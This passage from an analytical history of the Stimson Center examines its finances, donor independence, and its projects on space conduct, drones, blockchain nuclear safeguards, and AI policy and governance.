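| 2021 | 13.5 | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| 2022 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 6.4 |
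| 2023 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 14.9 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

The Stimson Center's *Funding & Finances* explains that revenue fluctuates because the Center counts a multi-year grant in the year the donor commits it. A surplus of $3.4 million in 2018, for example, was followed by two deficits that together slightly exceeded it. Spending is therefore a better guide to the Center's size. Between 2015 and 2024, spending grew 2.8 times and revenue 3.2 times. Only the balance sheet supports the Center's description of its growth, with net assets growing 4.2 times and total assets 4.5 times.

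Even 2.8 times makes the growth look larger than it was, because spending had fallen by a fifth in 2015, the year Finlay took over. Measured from 2014, it grew 2.2 times. Prices also rose by about a third between 2015 and 2024. To have quadrupled by the time Finlay died, spending would have had to reach about $19.5 million, nearly $6 million more than in 2024. Finlay did build a much larger institution, but "more than doubled" would be a safer description.

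The table shows that spending roughly doubled between Krepon's departure and 2011, then stalled and finally dropped. This record is less flattering to Laipson's years than the "sustained success" described in her successor's announcement.

Staff numbers are harder to compare. In 2022 Krepon put the budget at $13 million and the staff at over sixty. The Stimson Center's *Our Core Values* reports 76 employees in December 2025, plus 66 affiliates such as nonresident fellows. The 34 employees who were directors or deputy directors of programs outnumbered the 29 research staff, as one would expect of an organization that has grown by adding programs. The Center's published counts go back only to 2021, so they cannot show whether the staff quadrupled.

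The memorial notice also credits Finlay with transforming the Center's "business model," again without details. On the tax forms, grants and gifts rose from $1.7 million in 2015 to $11.6 million in 2024, while fees for services rose only from $2.8 million to $3.1 million. This suggests that he financed the expansion with bigger grants rather than more consulting. The categories are hard to compare across years, though. Fees fell from 33 percent of revenue in 2016 to 1 percent in 2017 and were back at 37 percent in 2021, which looks more like a change in bookkeeping than in the Center's work.

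### Who pays, and what they get

The usual objection to think tanks that take money from governments and companies is that funders can influence research without giving orders. Researchers know who renews the grant, and can avoid conclusions that would annoy the funder even if it never complains.

Stimson is exposed to this. The data company Impala, in *THE HENRY L STIMSON CENTER*, puts government grants at more than 35 percent of the Center's 2024 revenue, or over $5 million, but does not show how it got the figure. The federal audit record reproduced in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 366884* lists $1.51 million in US federal awards that the Center spent that year. If both figures are right, much of the rest of the grant money probably came from foreign governments, although the comparison is inexact because grants can be booked in one year and spent in another.

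The Center's ties to governments and companies go beyond grants. It held its 25th anniversary party at the Japanese ambassador's residence while running a program that studies the US alliance with Japan. 38 North has worked with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a US spy agency, on satellite images of North Korea's economy. Laipson sat on President Obama's Intelligence Advisory Board from 2009 to 2013, according to the Stimson Center's *Ellen Laipson*, while leading an institution that sought US government money. The Center invites representatives of corporate donors to join "strategic policy conversations" and meet its experts. Microsoft is its partner in a fellowship on responsible AI.

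The history of the website 38 North shows how a government funder can put pressure on a research institute. South Korean officials pressed Johns Hopkins to replace the director of its US-Korea Institute, which then ran the site. The university refused, and South Korea later cut off the institute's funding. South Korea said the problem was poor accounting, but Robert Gallucci, who chaired the institute and also sits on Stimson's board, considered it meddling. This happened before 38 North moved to Stimson, and there is no comparable public case involving Stimson's own funders.

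Laipson responded when news reports questioned foreign funding of think tanks, probably after a *New York Times* investigation in September 2014. In *A message from Stimson Center President and CEO Ellen Laipson*, she wrote that her staff carefully reviewed all funding arrangements and that the Center served "not the interests of any party" but peace and security for all. She would have been more persuasive if she had given an example of money the Center had turned down.

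The Stimson Center's *Funding Policy* (2024) bars it from taking money from anyone who dictates its findings, "explicitly or implicitly," or who limits what it may publish or whom it may talk to. The Center does no classified research for any sponsor. It publishes its donors every year, although the board's executive committee can approve an anonymous gift. Management reviews the Center's relationships with funders, so the people who raise the money also judge whether it came with conditions.

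Disclosure is the strongest part of the reply. Stimson Center's *2017 Funding Report* (2020) lists each donor, the amount given and the program it supported, down to $55.87 from Amazon's charity scheme. A reader of a paper on East Asia can therefore look up who funded the East Asia program. The Center has also become more precise about individual donors. In 2017 it placed small donors in a single band from $1 to $9,999, but Stimson Center's *2022 Donors and Funders* (2024) uses narrower bands, starting with $1 to $499. Transparify, a group that rates think tanks on how openly they report their funding, gave the Center its top score of five stars. Finlay, writing for the Stimson Center, took the score as proof of "the highest standards of integrity and transparency." The score is good evidence of transparency, but Transparify does not test whether funders influence the research.

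The Center has published work arguing that the United States could defend itself on a significantly smaller military budget, and it has called for an overhaul of American drone policy. These positions offer some reassurance that it is not beholden to the Pentagon or to arms companies.

The rules cannot govern the choice of subject. The Center has no endowment and depends on project funding, so it mostly studies what funders will pay for. Foundations have as much power over that choice as governments do. Krepon, for example, was writing a history of nuclear arms control when the foundation supporting the book lost interest in the topic, and he retired from the Center.

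### The cuts of 2025 and a sudden vacancy

In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development and canceled grants across the government. The Center's exposure was limited, since the federal awards it spent in 2024 came to about 11 percent of its budget. Its latest filing on ProPublica covers a period that ended just before the cuts, so its losses are not yet on record. There was no obvious retreat in 2025, when the Center started programs on Latin America and North Africa and relaunched its Korea program. It had 76 employees that December, more than Krepon had counted three years earlier. If New Security Beat did move to the Center because of the Wilson Center's collapse, the Center even gained something from the cuts. Foreign and private money probably offset some of the loss, which is an argument for the mixed funding that Blechman had wanted and Krepon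 had been slow to accept.

Finlay died of gallbladder cancer on June 3, 2026, aged 53. Rachel Stohl, the senior vice president for research, became acting president. She had worked with Finlay for more than fifteen years. The Center does not appear to have named a permanent successor by late September.

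## How emerging technologies and AI entered the agenda

### Rules of the road for space

The Center's first long effort on a newer technology was the space project, which Krepon turned to when South Asia frustrated him. In 2002 the Center proposed a code of conduct for countries that operate satellites. Armed forces relied on satellites for communications, navigation and warning of missile attack, and the United States, Russia and China could all develop anti-satellite weapons.

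A treaty on space weapons seemed out of reach. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiates such treaties, needs consensus among 65 countries and had made no progress for over a decade, according to the Stimson Center's *Space*. The only earlier attempt at a superpower ban, under President Carter, failed because space weapons proved too hard to define and verify. That difficulty remains, since a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also ram it. An article from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, predicted that a treaty would take "many, many years" and recommended Stimson's code as something governments could adopt sooner.

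The code would regulate behavior rather than hardware. The American and Soviet navies had agreed in 1972 on how their ships should act near each other, and a 1989 agreement covered other dangerous military practices. Neither agreement required giving up ships or planes. Such an executive agreement also doesn't need a vote in the Senate, which had rejected the test ban three years before the Center made its proposal.

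In October 2007 specialists from Canada, France, Japan, Russia and the United States, working in a personal capacity, finished a model code for conduct in space, which the Stimson Center published. The code gives states a right to operate in space without interference, including for military support. In return, they must limit debris, share traffic information, consult one another about worrying activities and refrain from "harmful interference" with space objects. The code does not define that term or provide for inspections, and it preserves the right of self-defense, so a government that attacked a satellite could claim to be complying.

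The Stimson Center's *Code of Conduct* includes a Chinese group among the partners, but the 2007 text names no one from China. The gap is awkward because China had destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test that January, scattering thousands of pieces of debris.

The European Union introduced its own voluntary code in 2008 and revised it several times. A book from the Indian think tank IDSA reprints Stimson's text beside the European one, which suggests that specialists outside the Center saw its draft as part of the same effort. In January 2012 the Obama administration agreed to help develop an international code, but SpaceNews reported that it ruled out any code that would constrain national security. China and Russia endorsed the idea of a code in a UN experts' report in July 2013 but did not support the European text, and India and Brazil also had reservations. Talks in New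 York in July 2015 ended without agreement. The following February, Krepon (2016) wrote that Russia and China seemed uninterested in negotiating.

No group of governments adopted the code, but many governments later supported one part of it. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and that December 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on others to do the same. Debris from earlier tests, including one by Russia in 2021, probably did more to bring this about than the Center's draft.

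### The drone task force

The Center returned to Blechman's method of putting well-known people behind specific proposals when it took up armed drones. In May 2013 President Obama promised to consider more oversight of lethal strikes outside war zones, and the Center set up a ten-member task force in response. John Abizaid, a retired general who had commanded American forces in the Middle East, and Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor and former Pentagon official, co-chaired it. Rachel Stohl, now the Center's acting president, directed the project. The members included a former CIA general counsel and John Bellinger, a lawyer from the George W. Bush administration.

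The task force published the Stimson Center's *Recommendations and Report of the Task Force on US Drone Policy* in June 2014. Bellinger's summary, *Report of the Stimson Center Task Force on Drone Policy* (2014), lists eight recommendations on the strategy behind the strikes, oversight and transparency, international law, and export controls on drone technology. The members wanted the government to disclose how many strikes it had carried out, where, and how many people had died, including civilians. They objected to "a long-term killing program based on secret rationales." Brooks told NPR that individual strikes could succeed while the wider problem spread, because its causes were political.

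The panel concentrated on current counterterrorism strikes and did not take up future autonomous warfare, according to TechYes' *Americas drone program risks longer more frequent wars report says*, a copy of a news article from the time. That was a sensible choice in 2014, when human crews were operating the drones and the dispute was about whom the president could order them to kill. Because the panel largely left autonomy aside, its report is only a distant precursor to the Center's work on AI.

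In February 2016 the Center gave the administration mostly poor or failing grades on the recommendations. That July the administration finally reported that 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians, but it did not say where the strikes had taken place. The task force deserves at most part of the credit. Human rights groups and members of Congress had wanted the figures for years, and a federal appeals court had released part of the legal argument for killing an American citizen in Yemen three days before the task force's report came out. In 2019 President Trump canceled the requirement for annual reports on civilian deaths from such strikes.

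### A ledger for nuclear material

The Center's next technology project grew directly out of its nonproliferation work. Cindy Vestergaard, who had worked on disarmament for Canada's foreign ministry, joined in 2016 and directed its nuclear safeguards program. Safeguards are the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civilian nuclear material has not gone into weapons. In *Better Than a Floppy*, a paper for the Stanley Center, an American foundation, Vestergaard (2019) proposed keeping the accounts with distributed ledger technology, the record-keeping method behind bitcoin, often called blockchain.

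She then helped build one. In 2019 the Center partnered with Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, and the University of New South Wales in Australia, and in March 2020 the partners unveiled a prototype called SLAFKA. The name is short for "shared ledger SAFKA," SAFKA being the central database that Finland already used. In a 2022 journal article, Vestergaard and a co-author credited the Carnegie Corporation, one of the founders' original backers, with funding their research.

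The Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial* uses a fictional version of Finland with three operators and three regulators. FTPower and PVO run nuclear power plants, and DGROrg apparently runs an underground repository for spent fuel. FinREG is the national regulator. RegionREG and WorldREG are above it and correspond to the European authorities and the IAEA.

Suppose FTPower sends a spent fuel assembly to DGROrg. In a system of this type, FTPower enters the assembly's identification number, its uranium and plutonium content and its destination, and signs the entry with a digital key that only it holds. The software checks that FTPower's account contains the assembly. DGROrg can see the entry but PVO cannot, because each facility sees only the material it holds or is about to receive. When the assembly arrives, DGROrg checks it and signs for it, and the software moves it from FTPower's account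 to DGROrg's. FinREG can follow the whole transaction and doesn't have to match separate reports, because the sender and receiver share one record.

The ledger also makes later changes easy to detect. The software groups entries into blocks and calculates a fingerprint for each block, a string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit. Each block also contains the previous block's fingerprint. If someone at FTPower later changed 5 kilograms of plutonium to 4 in block 20, that block's fingerprint would no longer match the copy stored in block 21. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later block and replace the copies that other participants hold. SLAFKA runs on Hyperledger Fabric, software for ledgers with a limited, approved membership, so it does not need the enormous computing power that Bitcoin uses to prevent cheating among strangers.

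The test showed that the partners could build such a system for one country's accounts and keep each operator's data confidential. The Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Prototype* describes it, roughly accurately, as a demonstration of how a ledger "could be used" to check data and make reporting more efficient. Nuclear Engineering International quoted the Finnish regulator as saying the pilot was meant to find out whether blockchain would solve its problems with keeping records for a very long time. These problems are serious for Finland, where spent fuel will stay underground long after today's computer systems are gone.

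A STUK official said in Stimson Center's *Blockchain Prototype for Safeguarding Nuclear Material Unveiled & Demonstrated* that authorities could verify that the registered data was "correct and unchanged," but the ledger only lets them verify that it is unchanged. If FTPower enters 4 kilograms when the assembly contains 5, every participant will have a copy of the same wrong number. The ledger also can't show whether a sealed container holds fuel or scrap metal, and it has no record of a plant that nobody declared. Inspectors still have to count, measure and look around, but the ledger stops an operator from quietly rewriting the accounts after an inspection has raised questions.

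Finland may not have needed a blockchain, however. According to an article from the Stanley Center, the technology is "not a magic bullet", and its specific use is to let parties who distrust one another share data without a central authority. Finland has a central authority, and an ordinary database with digital signatures and good backups would meet most of its needs. The argument for a shared ledger is stronger internationally, where operators, national regulators and the IAEA keep separate records and governments do not always trust one another. But those governments would have to agree to use it. Vestergaard and her colleagues explored whether states would accept the technology at a workshop with 15 participants from nine of the IAEA's more than 170 member states, described in *Evaluating Member State Acceptance of Blockchain for Nuclear Safeguards* (Frazar, Vestergaard and colleagues,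 2019).

SLAFKA remained a prototype. Vestergaard spent part of 2023 as a vice president at DataTrails, which sells software for tracing where data came from. She later returned to the Center to lead a program called Converging Technologies and Global Security. The program covers AI, 3D printing, genetic engineering and ledgers.

### AI as a research area

Around 2019, the Center, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stanley Center convened Swiss-funded discussions on military AI. The organizers worried that AI could speed up conflicts and loosen human control over weapons, concerns familiar to people who had worked on nuclear crises. Regular work on AI began several years later. The Center's website listed AI as a research area by April 2026, and by June it was one of three "emerging issues," along with critical minerals and nuclear disruption.

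The AI work is recent and spread across several programs. Of the 12 latest publications listed on the June copy of the Stimson Center's *AI Security*, five came from the Korea program, including a study by Michael Barnhart of how North Korea uses AI in its cyber operations, economy and armed forces. The other seven came from the cyber and Southeast Asia programs, Vestergaard's program, and the Strategic Foresight Hub, which studies long-term trends. Several deal mainly with subjects other than AI, such as online scams or deterring cyberattacks, and one covers a topic far from arms control, women losing jobs to AI.

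The Stimson Center's *AI Policy for Stimson Publications* (2025) asks the Center's own authors to be "thoughtful and judicious" about using AI, partly because of the energy it consumes, and says that AI should not replace original thought.

### Microsoft's fellows

The Foresight Hub grew more from new staff and funding than from the founders' agenda. Its director, Julian Mueller-Kaler, and Mathew Burrows, a former intelligence official who leads one of its programs, both came from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. Burrows had drafted later editions of the *Global Trends* forecasts that Laipson once helped manage, so the hub is linked to the Center's past through her career rather than Krepon's or Blechman's.

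The hub's main AI project is a fellowship, begun in 2023, for people from developing countries. Fellows receive a stipend, meet online and write about how AI affects their regions. Stimson Center's *Responsible AI Fellowship* lists essays on Central Asia's digital transformation, the Thai government's use of AI to work more efficiently, and courts, where AI can help manage cases but may weaken trust in judges. Other essays apply feminist criticism to AI in Africa and Indian philosophy to new technology. This range is unusual for a Washington think tank, and the fellows know places that most American writing on AI doesn't cover.

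Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI pays for the fellowship. According to the Stimson Center, two Microsoft employees help run it, and both sit on the Center's Loomis Council. Microsoft (2024) said it wanted more diverse voices in the discussion of responsible AI, and it lists the program among the ways it gathers feedback from around the world. Some fellows traveled to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The company therefore gets useful knowledge of future markets and some goodwill, and the fellows get an audience they might not otherwise reach. But a fellow who argued that poor countries should avoid depending on American cloud companies would be doing so in a program that one of those companies funds.

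### "Verify then trust"

Vestergaard's AI work is much closer to the Center's origins. Canada's foreign ministry commissioned her to write about new technologies and weapons of mass destruction for a G7 program to prevent the spread of such weapons. In *A Critical Juncture*, Vestergaard (2025) argued that inspectors can no longer follow Reagan's motto, "trust but verify." Someone with AI tools can forge test certificates for counterfeit reactor parts, falsify safeguards data, or tamper with the data used to train a detection system so that it misses what it should catch. Inspectors must therefore establish that a document or video is genuine before drawing conclusions from it, an approach she called "verify then trust."

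She suggested ledgers as part of the answer, because they can show who handled a piece of data and when. Ledgers have the same limit as SLAFKA. They can show that nobody has altered a video since the camera recorded it, but not whether someone staged the scene.

Her most alarming example came from drug research, where scientists repurposed an AI model and generated a list of 40,000 toxic molecules, including nerve agents, in under six hours. These were only computer predictions, and a terrorist would still have to make the chemical without being killed by it. On nuclear weapons, she warned that AI whose workings nobody can follow might make leaders quicker to act and more likely to miscalculate. The usual remedy is to keep a human "in the loop," but she noted that regulators have seldom discussed at which points in a decision the human matters most. This is a good criticism, since an officer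 with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation has little real control over the decision.

The paper is weaker on forecasts and remedies. Vestergaard thought that AI agents able to set and pursue goals might be a decade away, yet by late 2026 agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If anything, this makes her warnings more urgent. Her advice to governments, companies and universities is mostly to cooperate, fund research and agree on vocabulary, whereas Krepon's space code at least specified what governments should refrain from doing.

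The Stimson Center's *Artificial Intelligence & Strategic Trade Controls* also starts from nonproliferation, and looks at how governments and exporters could limit the security risks of AI while keeping its benefits. Export controls worked fairly well for centrifuge parts and suit AI chips because both have to be manufactured and shipped. They are less suited to trained models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy.

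### AI at the Security Council

In 2024 the Center's cyber program began studying what the United Nations Security Council could do about cyberattacks, and it has since extended the project to AI. The Center's *AI on the Agenda* describes the Council's debate of September 24, 2025, where many countries raised military AI and autonomous weapons. The United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI," and Russia thought the Council would duplicate work under way elsewhere. Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism," and Algeria did not want Africa to become a "lab rat" for new technology.

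The UN Security Council was not going to regulate AI, because Washington and Moscow both opposed it and both held vetoes. The Center's commentary instead favored modest steps, such as Slovenia's suggestion of regular briefings on how AI affects the conflicts already before the Council. Allison Pytlak's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, which the Center published in January 2026, discussed a statement that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece had issued on New Year's Eve. The four countries took no position on who should govern AI, and Pytlak thought this vagueness useful because it let the Council keep watching the subject without a fight over jurisdiction. She also warned that poor countries that adopt AI before they have basic cyber defenses "may import vulnerabilities faster than capabilities."

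This is the old reasoning behind confidence-building measures. The Council held an informal dialogue on AI on September 2, 2026, according to *Aware but Unwired*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation. But Council members had been debating the subject since 2023 and could have arranged the dialogue without the Stimson Center's suggestion.

Stimson Center's *Nuclear Disruption* (2025), the prospectus for an initiative that invokes Krepon and Blechman, is the clearest attempt to connect AI to the founders' subject. It lists ten experts, including Vestergaard, and covers regional crises, the arms race among the United States, Russia and China, and new kinds of reactor. The prospectus mentions AI in one sentence, as one of several technologies changing how states run reactors, verify agreements and make nuclear decisions. It ends with a staff member's address for readers who want to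 support the work.
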